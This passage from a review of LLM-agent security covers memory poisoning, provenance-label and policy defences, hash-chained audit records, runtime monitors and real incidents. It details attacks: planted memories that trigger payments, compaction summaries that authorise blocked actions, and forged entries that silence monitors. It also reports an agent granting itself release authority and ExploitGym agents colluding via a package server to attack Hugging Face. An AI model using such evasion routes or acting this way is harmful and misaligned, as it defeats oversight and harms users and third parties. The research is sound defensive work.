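The researchers supplied the labels in that test. In a second test, Qwen3.7-Max picked the message that best supported each new memory, and the harness derived the label from the sender's role. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the rate for authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. On the 70 pairs held out from model selection, the labels stopped all ten unauthorised actions, but with only 70 pairs, the true rate of unauthorised actions could still be as high as about 5%.

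The labelling was also easier than it would be in many deployments, because in the benchmark no tool can authorise anything. A company with an approvals system would need finer rules.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on two tasks. In the first, an agent reads outside content, such as a page telling it to resume a certain workflow in future, and a model writes a memory of that content. The memory often describes the workflow as the user's own habit. In the second task, the agent retrieves the memory and may take a risky action.

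Without a defence, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to the unauthorised action in 93% of the invented cases and 49% of those based on AgentDojo. A filter that looked for harmful content reduced the 93% to 20%, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions. It stopped no additional attacks in a set written to be less direct. The memories Qwen wrote often contained nothing that looked like an attack.

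The paper's defence, PPMF, has the platform record each memory's source in a field that the model can't edit. A program then compares that source with the risk of the proposed action. Purchases, credential changes and other actions with outside effects need a confirmation recorded by the platform, not just text that says "user-confirmed".

No unauthorised high-risk action got through in the tests, and the confirmed legitimate ones still worked. Most of this result follows from the rule itself, provided the platform's records are correct. Every legitimate task came with a recorded confirmation. A preference the user mentioned only in an earlier session would not be enough to authorise these actions, and the main test doesn't measure how often that would hinder legitimate tasks.

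### When a summary takes the place of the user's request

Compaction can defeat even a defence designed not to read untrusted text. Progent, like Sapien, relies on a policy that a model writes from the user's request, so it is safe only if the text treated as that request really came from the user.

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the model-written summary as a user message, and Progent looks for the user's request in user messages.

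In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much he spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user's question gives no reason for one. The session then grows long enough to trigger compaction, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats this entry as the user's request and writes a new policy that permits the payment.

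The summary can also override something the user did say. In another test, the user gave the account for his rent, an attacker planted a notice giving a different account, and the user then asked the agent to pay. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

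Progent normally writes one policy per session, which would avoid this. Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request because agents completed 68% of later tasks that way, compared with only 12% under a fixed policy. The weakness therefore comes from combining compaction with policy updates, and long sessions need both.

The models that wrote the summaries usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged a planted account number. Fei and colleagues prove that no amount of improvement in reading would fully solve this. Let p(L) be the probability that a system allows a value from a legitimate record and p(A) the probability that it allows one from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, with nothing else to say who wrote it, then

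p(L) − p(A) ≤ TV(L, A)

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if a reader could always tell them apart. If the distance is 0.05 and the system accepts 95% of genuine account numbers, it must accept at least 90% of forged ones. At a distance of 0, it accepts both equally often, as in the invoice example.

The proposed remedy is to let the agent read the summary while the policy-writing model reads only what the user wrote. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. Before the model writes a policy, the harness checks that the messages are genuine, complete and in order. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing. Without the completeness check, an attacker could remove a message in which the user cancelled a payment.

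No attack succeeded in 40 attacked episodes, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Eight attacks designed to evade the defence also failed, including some that got past the researchers' version of a simpler filter used in Codex. The tags don't help when the user lets a document supply a value, for example by asking the agent to pay whatever account the invoice gives. Telling a real invoice from a forged one then requires authenticating the invoice's source.

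### The lowest-authority rule

Keeping the user's messages verbatim works for requests, but an agent also needs to summarise and combine what it has learned. A harness can handle this with a rule that derived state takes the lowest authority of its inputs:

authority(summary) = min( authority(input 1), …, authority(input n) )

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to Kenneth Biba's 1977 low-water-mark policy, under which reading untrusted data lowers the reader's integrity level to that of the data. Applying the policy to summaries makes sense because a summary can repeat anything in its inputs, including a planted instruction.

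In this example, web pages have authority 1 and the user has authority 3. The user writes "Book only refundable rooms", and a web page says that the Hotel Aurora offers refunds until Friday. The agent summarises both as "User wants refundable rooms; the Aurora refunds until Friday". The summary's authority is min(3, 1) = 1. If the page had also claimed that the user prefers to pay in advance, that claim would also have authority 1 and couldn't justify a payment.

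But the user's own condition has also dropped from 3 to 1. The harness can no longer treat it as an instruction, so the summary no longer requires the agent to look for a refundable room. The rule can therefore make an agent less safe when it applies to restrictions, which is a good reason to keep restrictions on a separate protected list, as Shah and Kathrotia suggest.

The loss grows with the number of inputs. If a share p of inputs is untrusted and a summary draws on n inputs independently, the chance that it keeps the user's authority is (1 − p)^n. With 5% untrusted inputs and 20 inputs per summary, that chance is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the agent later merges 20 such summaries, almost none of the results keep the user's authority. Real inputs aren't independent, since an agent tends to read several web pages in a row, but combining them still never raises the label.

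Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of giving every memory the lowest authority found anywhere in its conversation. Unauthorised actions and completed authorised tasks both fell to 5.1%. Nearly all of these came from GPT-5.4 mini, which often ignored labels, while the other models took almost no actions, authorised or unauthorised.

The rule is much less restrictive if the harness applies it to each claim separately. PPMF does this by taking the minimum authority only over the sources that support each claim. In the hotel summary, the condition about refunds keeps authority 3 and the statement about the Aurora gets 1. To do this, the harness has to identify which sources support which claim. PPMF uses stored pointers where they exist and otherwise matches details such as account numbers and web addresses. If several sources match, it uses the lowest authority among them.

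Mistakes in this matching could give a memory too much authority. In Zhan and colleagues' end-to-end test, the predicted labels were wrong for 1.3% of 4,453 memories, and about half of the errors were of this kind. None of the errors led to an unauthorised action in the test, but an attacker who knew the matching method could try to cause them.

### Applying and relaxing the rule

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) relaxes the rule by ignoring weak influences. When an agent writes a memory, the system records which earlier entries the agent drew on and estimates how strongly each influenced the result, for example by asking a second model. An untrusted entry passes on its label only if its estimated influence is above a threshold. If the Aurora page had barely affected the hotel summary, the user's condition could keep its authority.

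An attacker can exploit this if the planted text passes through several rewrites, each with a weaker link than the last. Ouyang and Hou model a case where the first link has strength 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker. The fifth link has strength 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3, which looks safe for a single rewrite, would miss it. They recommend a threshold of 0.1 or lower for five rewrites, which makes the system behave more like the strict rule.

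In a simulation with scripted attacks and no live model, MemLineage stopped every attack of three types. Checking only who had signed each entry did not stop them all. MemLineage also stopped all six attacks in a small AgentDojo test set up to be vulnerable. Ouyang and Hou leave the case of an attacker who probes the system to find its threshold for later work.

ClawMMU instead treats the model as an input with the lowest authority, because planted text may have influenced anything it writes. Even a summary drawn only from the user's message would therefore get the lowest label. Only the owner can raise that label, by approving the entry directly or giving permission in advance. The model may still read the summary and use it to plan, but a protected value in a tool call, such as the payee, must come from a source with enough authority.

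The design also lets the owner revoke sources that turn out to be bad. Each source has a counter that goes up when the owner revokes the source, and each memory stores the counter values of everything it came from. An outdated value shows that the memory depends on a revoked source, even after someone restores an old backup. ClawMMU doesn't exist as working software yet, so nobody knows how often it would ask the owner for approval. It could be very often, because every memory the model writes starts at the lowest level.

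*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids that drawback by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. A second model without tools searches the untrusted memories and returns only opaque references to them. If the main model requests the contents or tries to use them in a sensitive tool call, a confirmation gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A summary of untrusted text remains untrusted, as the rule requires, until someone confirms it at the gate.

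The first of PerMIT's two theorems is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second covers two runs with the same trusted starting point, user input and random choices, but different untrusted memories. If the gate shows the same things and receives the same answers in both runs, the agent behaves identically, so hidden text can affect the agent only by changing what the gate displays.

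Both theorems assume that the harness labels sources correctly, that stored entries can't change and that the gate displays values faithfully. They also count anything that passes the gate as trusted, even if it is false. If a person approves everything, as Metere warns people do, the theorems still hold but every attack gets through. An AI model can also operate the gate, and no attacks succeeded when this was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for planted memories that take effect in later sessions. But that model has to judge text an attacker may have written. Jiang and colleagues checked the proofs by computer for a single user, but not for their extension that lets users rely on one another's confirmations.

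A confirmation also specifies less than a user might expect, because it applies to one value and one tool but not to a particular task, purpose, time, position in the call or the other values used with it. Suppose a user confirms a cleaner's account number for the payment tool in March and types 900 as the rent in April. The first theorem would allow a payment of 900 to the cleaner in May, because the user supplied or confirmed both values.

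## Fault-injection and replay studies of joined records

Source labels, user confirmations and state diffs each cover one part of an agent's history, so an investigator has to connect them to trace a payment back to its source. Researchers have tested such joined records by fault injection, causing known failures and counting how many the records reveal. They have also used replay, running a checking program over logs from earlier experiments.

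### What one record contains

Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write a record every time it moves state. They distinguish eight kinds of transfer: reading an observation, assembling the context, compaction, writing to memory, consolidation, taking an action, rolling back, and delegating to a sub-agent. Every record has the same six fields. The example shows how they might look for history A of the invoice case, when the agent saved a web page's claim that finance had approved payments to account X.

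| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Type of transfer, step, session, time, and the hash of the previous record | Memory write, session 12, step 6, 10:42 |
| (ii) | The component that acted, who is responsible for it, and the permissions and approvals in force | The model, working for an employee; no approval |
| (iii) | Identifier, hash and labels of each piece of text that went in | Segment 31, untrusted |
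| (iv) | The same for each piece that came out, with pointers to stored full text | Memory entry 7, untrusted |
| (v) | Checks and their results, the user's constraints, and details specific to the transfer | No source check in force |
| (vi) | For actions and rollbacks, identifiers of the saved state and of the server's cache | Empty |

Fields (iii) and (iv) join the records. A piece of text keeps its identifier and hash as it leaves one transfer and enters the next, so an auditor can match the output of one record with the input of another. Field (ii) also holds the number of times the agent has used each approval.

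Field (vi) is meant to catch cached computations that survive a rollback. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. If the record ties each restored state to a cache identifier, an auditor can check whether the harness started with a fresh cache. Some commercial providers hide their cache, in which case the record can only note that the information is missing.

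The records are small because the full text stays in a separate protected store. In Shah and Kathrotia's implementation, they averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand transfers. Writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Screenshots need far more space because the harness can't fetch an old screen again and has to keep the image.

### How a hash chain exposes edits and deletions

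In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, the hash of each log entry covers the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its content:

h(n) = SHA-256( h(n−1), n, content(n) )

SHA-256 is a standard function whose result changes completely if any part of its input changes. In a log with five entries, this has the following effects:

- If someone edits entry 3, its content no longer matches its hash. Recomputing that hash breaks the link from entry 4, so the intruder has to rewrite every later entry as well.
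- If someone deletes entry 3, the numbering jumps from 2 to 4, and entry 4 refers to a hash that is no longer in the log.
- If someone deletes entry 5, nothing breaks, because entries 1 to 4 still form a valid chain.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes that the third case looks the same as a log that was always shorter. Its verifier can therefore compare the log with a separately stored copy of the latest hash and entry count. A separate copy is also needed to catch an administrator who rewrites the whole log and recomputes every hash. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation prevents this by an intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key, though not by an administrator who has it.

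Outside copies leave a gap between one copy and the next. *Agent Flight Recorder* can publish a hash on a public blockchain after every 100 events, for $2.30 per 100,000 events. An intruder who takes over the machine halfway through a batch may be able to alter the events since the last publication. The intruder also controls what enters the log from then on, so the chain protects the history before the break-in but can't guarantee that later entries are true.

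A valid chain doesn't show that an entry was correct when the harness wrote it. If the harness labels a web page as a message from the user, the chain preserves the mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore treat correctness and protection against tampering as separate properties of a record.

Privacy rules can also limit what an auditor finds. aiAuthZ calculates its hashes from digests of the stored text, so an operator can make old content unreadable and still verify the chain. An auditor would then find proof that the agent had read something but couldn't see what it was. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep any session text that contributed to a memory entry for as long as the entry exists.

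### From the payment back to the web page

With these records, an auditor can trace the payment in history A as follows:

1. The action record for the payment lists the text it drew on, including memory entry 7 and its hash.
2. The context-assembly record shows that the harness loaded entry 7 from persistent memory in that session.
3. A memory-write record from a month earlier lists entry 7 as its output and segment 31 as its input.
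4. An observation record lists segment 31 as text that the browser tool fetched from the supplier's website.

In history B, the last step would lead to the finance manager's message instead. The auditor compares hashes at every step. If entry 7 had one hash when the agent saved it and another when the agent paid, the entry changed in between. A consolidation record might explain the change. If no record does, someone may have edited the memory store directly.

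This route still doesn't show that the entry caused the payment. Wang and colleagues classify such a dependence as an inference, unlike the links the harness can log directly. An investigator might test that inference by replaying the session without the entry to see whether the agent still pays.

The same method also finds failures that no attacker caused. A compaction record lists the user's constraints before and after compaction, so an auditor can find the step where one disappeared. Without such links, people and programs have to guess which step caused the failure. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in 14.2% of cases.

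### A test with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 multi-step runs. Half were fault-free, but included approved privileged actions, compactions and rollbacks that a poor detector might flag. The other half had planted faults from six families, with 20 runs each:

- an injected instruction in an observation, with a false claim about its source
- a user's constraint that compaction drops, either outright or by paraphrase
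- a memory that gains authority during consolidation
- an approval that the agent uses again after a rollback
- a rollback that leaves the server's cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeds its permissions or mishandles untrusted data.

The researchers compared their records with a log of tool calls and with a lifecycle trace, which records an agent's operations in sequence in the standard OpenTelemetry format.

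| Records | Faulty runs flagged (recall) | Fault-free runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Lifecycle trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, deterministic checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The lifecycle trace had no lasting record of approvals, so the detector flagged many privileged actions that someone had approved. It flagged fault-free runs more often than faulty ones, which made an alarm weak evidence of a fault-free run.

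The deterministic checks compare hashes, identifiers, labels and counts without calling a model. They missed ten faults, and in each one a summary had lost a constraint through paraphrasing without dropping an identifier. The full records, which include checks by a model, missed only two.

Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see how often an auditor could still find the step where a fault began. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of runs.

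| Fields removed | Faults traced to the right step | Faults no longer traced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | – |
| (iii) and (iv), the links between pieces of text | 48.3% | 60 |
| (ii) and (vi), approvals and cache identifiers | 65.0% | 40 |
| (v), what changed during rewriting | 83.3% | 18 |

The three losses add up to 118, the number of faults that the full records located. The simplest explanation is that each fault depended on only one group of fields. The sizes of the losses also fit this explanation, since three fault families concern the source of text or permissions passed along with it, two concern approvals and caches, and one concerns compaction.

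That neat match calls for caution because the same researchers built the faults and the checks, and each fault seems to have had a field designed to reveal it. The test shows that these records contain the information needed to find these six kinds of failure, and that tool-call logs mostly lack it. It is weak evidence about failures that nobody anticipated or incidents that combine several faults. Shah and Kathrotia say that broader tests with live models in production are still needed.

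There were no false alarms in 120 fault-free runs, but the true false positive rate could still be about 2.5%. At that rate, if 1% of runs were faulty, only about 28% of alarms would be real. A false positive rate of 0.1% would raise that share to about 91%, but showing that the rate is that low would take around 3,000 fault-free runs without an alarm.

A prevalence of 1% may be far too low for some faults. On ConPACT, a benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. If a real agent lost constraints anywhere near as often as in that benchmark, most alarms about lost constraints would be genuine.

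### Replaying attacks that other researchers recorded

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC rather than designing their own attacks. STAC is a set of 483 attacks made up of tool calls that look harmless individually. Without running any agents, they passed the logs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks a sequence of events against rules about what must have happened earlier.

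Their basic rule flags an action a if

risky(a) and there is no earlier approved(a)

Five versions of it cover deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. Together they flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. In about half of those AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came early enough for someone to intervene before the final harmful call.

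The rules also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. Three other monitoring programs gave the same results as MonPoly on STAC, so a software error is probably not the cause. The problem was that AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the second half of the rule was always true and the program flagged every risky type of action. In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to pay people, it flagged about four in five harmless runs.

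Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs that a program can't tell apart if it reads only the last call. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The legitimate payment goes to a supplier who appears in the transactions, while the fraudulent one goes to an account number that appears only in an email.

The paper defines five levels of detail, R0 to R4, to measure what further information would add. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The figures are for GPT-4o on banking tasks and use only the rule about moving money.

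| Level | What the log adds | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms silenced by a forged entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | – |
| R1 | Who receives the money | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| R2 | A verified source for the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| R3 | Which approval covers the action | No data | No data | No data |
| R4 | Time, and the state before and after | No data | No data | No data |

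At R0, the rule flags every payment. At R1, it flags only payments to recipients who don't appear in earlier account records, which reduces false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs. That sample is small, but the narrower rule also removed 75 alarms across 700 harmless banking runs with various models.

An R1 alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.9, compared with 1.8 at R0. But if 1% of runs were attacks, only about 3% of R1 alarms would indicate real attacks. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules to select runs for human review, but don't consider the rules precise enough to block actions.

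### Tying each result to the call that produced it

The rule at R1 accepts as genuine anything in the log that looks like an account record, but text inside an email, a web page or a tool's output can be written to look as if it came from any source. When the researchers added a forged entry to each of 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged, 94% of the alarms disappeared. The runs were already over, so the forged entries affected only the monitor's output and not the agent's behaviour.

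At R2, the monitor ignores what the text claims. The harness has a record of every call the agent made and can attach the call's identifier to the result that comes back. A payee p then counts as known only if

the agent made a lookup t, and the result returned for t contains p

A forged entry can copy the format of an account record, but it isn't the result of an account lookup. With a rule that account records must come from an account lookup, none of the forged entries silenced an alarm. The detection rate and the false alarms on the original runs did not change.

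R1 and R2 perform identically until someone forges an entry, so an operator who tested the two rules only on unaltered logs would have no reason to choose the safer one.

Binding a result to its call doesn't help if an attacker controls the tool or can forge the lookup as well. Binding also shows only which tool the text came from. An attacker's email can arrive through a genuine call to read the inbox, so the policy has to specify which tools can be used to verify a payee, as it does for approvals. Account records aren't fully reliable either, because they may include a stranger who once sent the user money.

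### Why the attack logs contain no approvals

Kekatos and colleagues couldn't test R3 and R4 because none of the 1,545 banking runs in that part of the study contained an approval or a timestamp. Without times, a program can't enforce a rule that consent expires. Under a 24-hour limit, for example, it should allow an agent to export data 12 hours after the user consented but block the export after 48. The researchers demonstrated this rule on logs they wrote themselves, which shows that MonPoly can apply it but not how accurate it would be in practice.

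Approvals were missing because of how the benchmarks work. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, and so never has a chance to approve a proposed action. STAC averages 2.61 user messages per run, but only 3 of its 483 attacks (0.6%) include an approval before the harmful step.

The researchers compared these with 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, in which agents handle airline and retail customer service and are instructed to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. The runs average 7.08 user messages, and in 1,039 runs (52.5%) the customer explicitly approved a change before the agent made it. Approvals are therefore common in agent logs when the set-up allows them.

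AgentDojo and STAC contain attacks but almost no approvals, while τ-bench contains approvals but no labelled attacks. Measuring how well an approval check works would require a benchmark with both. Kekatos and colleagues suggest building one, and list twelve fields it should record for each event, including the time, the approval, the session, and the state before and after.

Such a check might still raise many false alarms. The agent made a change in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, so in about two-fifths of those runs the search found no earlier permission. Some customers may have agreed in words the search didn't recognise. Others may never have been asked, and a strict rule would flag both groups.

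### Who gave the approval

A log can contain an approval that should not have counted. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that organises medical evacuations. The agent could share a casualty's record with a partner only if someone had first authorised the release. But the agent also had the tool for granting that authority, and used it to grant the authority to itself. The check passed because it tested only for an earlier grant. A separate check on where records could go still blocked the prohibited releases.

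The researchers then added the issuer's identity to every grant and had the check ignore grants issued by the agent. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, this information belongs in field (ii). Excluding the agent is only a minimum, since the check would still accept a grant from a colleague who has no right to release medical records. The policy still has to name the people who may approve each kind of action.

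The record also has to show what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to hold a grant, approved by a signed-in person, that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The server's complete log has no such grant, so this email disproves the firm's claim.

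Tying the grant to the attachment's hash prevents consent to send one document from covering another, and it means the evidence doesn't rest on a log the agent wrote. If the server's log for that hour had been lost, Zhao would class the email as undecidable instead of assuming a violation. Even complete records wouldn't show whether the person understood what she was approving.

### What joined records still miss

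A hash chain reveals a missing entry only if the entry was once in the log. An action that the harness never recorded leaves no break in the chain, and Agent Flight Recorder explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches its log. Shah and Kathrotia also leave this problem open, as well as the problem of attackers flooding the log with events.

It is easy to leave a way around a validation check by accident. In the evacuation simulation, Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a casualty record in a prohibited place without going through the location check. They found each by a different accident, one of them when a live agent used the tool. They then wrote a test that attempts a prohibited placement with every tool that can place a record and requires each tool to refuse.

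Zhao proposes comparing the agent's log with one that the agent doesn't write, such as the log of a mail gateway that all external email has to pass through. The comparison has to run in both directions, as does Metere's comparison of file changes with approved actions. It can't find an action that is missing from the agent's log and also bypasses the gateway.

A compromised harness is a more serious problem, because it could write false records and chain them correctly. Shah and Kathrotia exclude this case from their design. Records can mislead even when nobody has attacked the harness. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by coding-agent harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from one harness, SWE-agent. Some left out tool calls, and others attributed the harness's own text to the model. Hash chaining would have preserved these errors, and an auditor would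 need an outside log to discover them.

Paraphrased constraints are difficult to check because a summary can weaken them without removing any names or numbers. For example, it could turn a user's instruction "Don't pay a new supplier until I've checked the account number" into "The user wants care with new suppliers". A program that matches identifiers would miss the change, and the agent might then pay without asking.

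Only a check of meaning can catch this, and Shah and Kathrotia haven't measured how often their model-based check catches it in real failures. The model that makes this check is open to injection, as is the model that assigns authority labels. Keeping the user's constraints on a separate list, as they propose, reduces dependence on the check, and on ConPACT this preserved most of the constraints.

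## What incidents and deployed agents show

Researchers running a fault-injection test know where the fault is because they planted it, but investigators of a real incident have only the records that someone happened to keep, and often nobody can say for certain whether there was a compromise.

### Links that tell an assistant what to remember

Microsoft (2026) describes "AI recommendation poisoning", a form of memory poisoning that companies use for advertising. A company's website has a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

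Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields such as health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Free tools generate the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The prompts are good evidence of what the companies wanted. They are much weaker evidence that anyone's memory changed, because several things have to happen between the link and a biased recommendation:

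| Step | What Microsoft reported |
|---|---|
| A company publishes a link with a memory instruction | 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies |
| A user clicks the link | No count |
| The assistant saves the instruction | No count; one demonstration with a fictional website |
| A later recommendation changes | Invented examples only |

Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred when its researchers tried to reproduce them. Some of the 50 prompts may therefore never have altered a memory. But the count came from email, so it would miss buttons that appeared only on websites.

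These links also expose a weakness in records of who sent each input. The link's text arrives as a message from the user, in the user's own session, so a record that listed only the sender would attribute the request to someone who is allowed to set preferences. The gate that Fei and colleagues propose would presumably accept the request too, since they count text that a user pastes into a message as the user's own. To recognise the compromise, the harness would have to record that a link had supplied the text.

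Microsoft gives security teams queries that search for links to AI assistants in which the link includes a prompt with words like "remember", "future" or "cite". A match can show that a link arrived, or that someone clicked it, but an investigator must check the assistant's saved memories to learn whether the prompt changed them. Microsoft gives no false positive rate for the queries, and a harmless link that asks for a summary with citations would also match.

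### How the finding changed in the retelling

The OECD's database of AI incidents includes an entry titled *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026). Its AI-generated summary attributes the attacks to more than 50 companies, but that figure seems to be the number of prompts.

Dash and colleagues cite the same finding as a real-world incident in Microsoft Azure, although the links targeted assistants from several companies and Microsoft had not confirmed that any memories were altered. Their list of incidents also includes the Amazon Bedrock case, which was a demonstration by Unit 42. Anyone who used such lists to estimate how often memory poisoning occurs would be counting attempts and demonstrations as compromises.

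In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia is more cautious, saying that attackers aren't using the technique broadly yet and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's count if "attackers" means criminals. But a company that plants a preference without the user's knowledge also compromises the agent's state, because it has no right to make that change.

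Kasabji offers no figures. He notes that memory poisoning may leave no malware or stolen credentials for existing security tools to find. If so, the lack of known criminal cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

### Staged attacks on a live agent

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. They call this the first real-world safety evaluation of OpenClaw. The services were real, but the researchers controlled all the accounts, ran Stripe in test mode and wrote the attacks themselves. The study therefore shows what planted state can do to a working agent, but does not measure how often anyone plants it.

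Most tests had two sessions. In the first, the researchers planted an item, such as a false note that the owner regularly issues batch refunds. In the second, they sent an innocent-sounding request for "the usual refund pass". The table shows how often the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

| Where the item was planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
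|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Memory or conversation | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| A skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

The identity files hold the agent's rules and the owner's profile. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

The study has unusually direct evidence for each step. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's files before and after the first session to confirm that the planted text had reached those files. They then checked for the harm outside the agent, such as an email that had arrived or a refund that Stripe had recorded.

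The test is less informative about how an outsider would get the text in. The test program sent its prompts through Telegram, which owners use to talk to OpenClaw, so an instruction to record a refund habit would have looked like it came from the owner. The same instruction in a stranger's email might have failed more often.

This also matters for the defence they tested, which told the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. On average, it cut the share of malicious changes that reached the files from 87% to 5%, but it also cut legitimate updates from 100% to 13% or less on every model. Sonnet 4.5 let through 16.8% of the malicious changes and only 13.2% of the legitimate ones. The researchers deliberately gave both sets of prompts the same structure, so a model that judged them by their text had little basis for telling them apart. An owner could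 still let the legitimate updates through by answering the approval requests, but would face the same interruptions as with StateGuard.

In one attack, the researchers installed a skill that looked up the user's IP address as promised while hidden code deleted the agent's workspace. A tool-call log would presumably show an ordinary lookup, but a state diff would show the missing files.

### What OpenClaw users report

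In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected security concerns from people who use or develop OpenClaw. They started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models selected 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 that described a concrete concern. The reviewers also kept 180 of the 358 issues tagged as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

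Access control problems made up 35% of the weaknesses Akhond and colleagues identified, followed by exposed data (18%) and injection (17%). They treat all of these as reports and did not check whether anyone could exploit them.

One Reddit user wrote that OpenClaw had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. This may be a sign of compromise by an injected instruction, but an overly broad default setting or a mistake by the model could also explain it. Identifying the cause would require records that a Reddit post doesn't provide.

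Another user complained that a set-up had no audit log, so nobody would know what had happened if something went wrong. Only 3.5% of the reported weaknesses concerned monitoring, but this is a poor measure of how well agents keep records, because users are likely to notice a missing log only when they need it. In one GitHub issue, poor logging made an agent's response to prompt injection harder to detect and analyse, and the developers fixed this by recording more.

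The number of relevant posts is uncertain. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. That check alone is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, the rejected posts would include roughly 350 missed reports, more than twice as many as the study found.

### Reconstructing a hidden message board

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

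The message board worked as shared memory. An agent that started with a clean prompt could still read requests from hundreds of other agents and might treat those requests as instructions. Nobody with the right to assign tasks had given the agents authority over one another.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI. The company could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, apart from redactions noted in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

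The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the package server's cache and about 1,300 agent transcripts. The cache held more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left there. The transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, helped the investigators find out who had posted this material, who had read it and what they did next.

The investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. From this sample, METR estimates that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. A message without a matching action reveals a gap in the log, which is the same idea behind Metere's comparison of file changes with logged actions.

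| Question | Evidence | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents post? | Copy of the server's cache | Messages sent elsewhere; possible deletions |
| Which agent wrote a message? | Matching actions in the transcripts | Segments missing from most transcripts |
| When did each action happen? | Times reconstructed by the investigators and checked against 20 exact ones | Small errors in timing |
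| What did each agent run? | Tool calls in the transcripts | Falsified entries in about 7% of transcripts |
| Why did agents join the attack? | The models' written reasoning | Whether the investigators' AI tools summarised it fairly |

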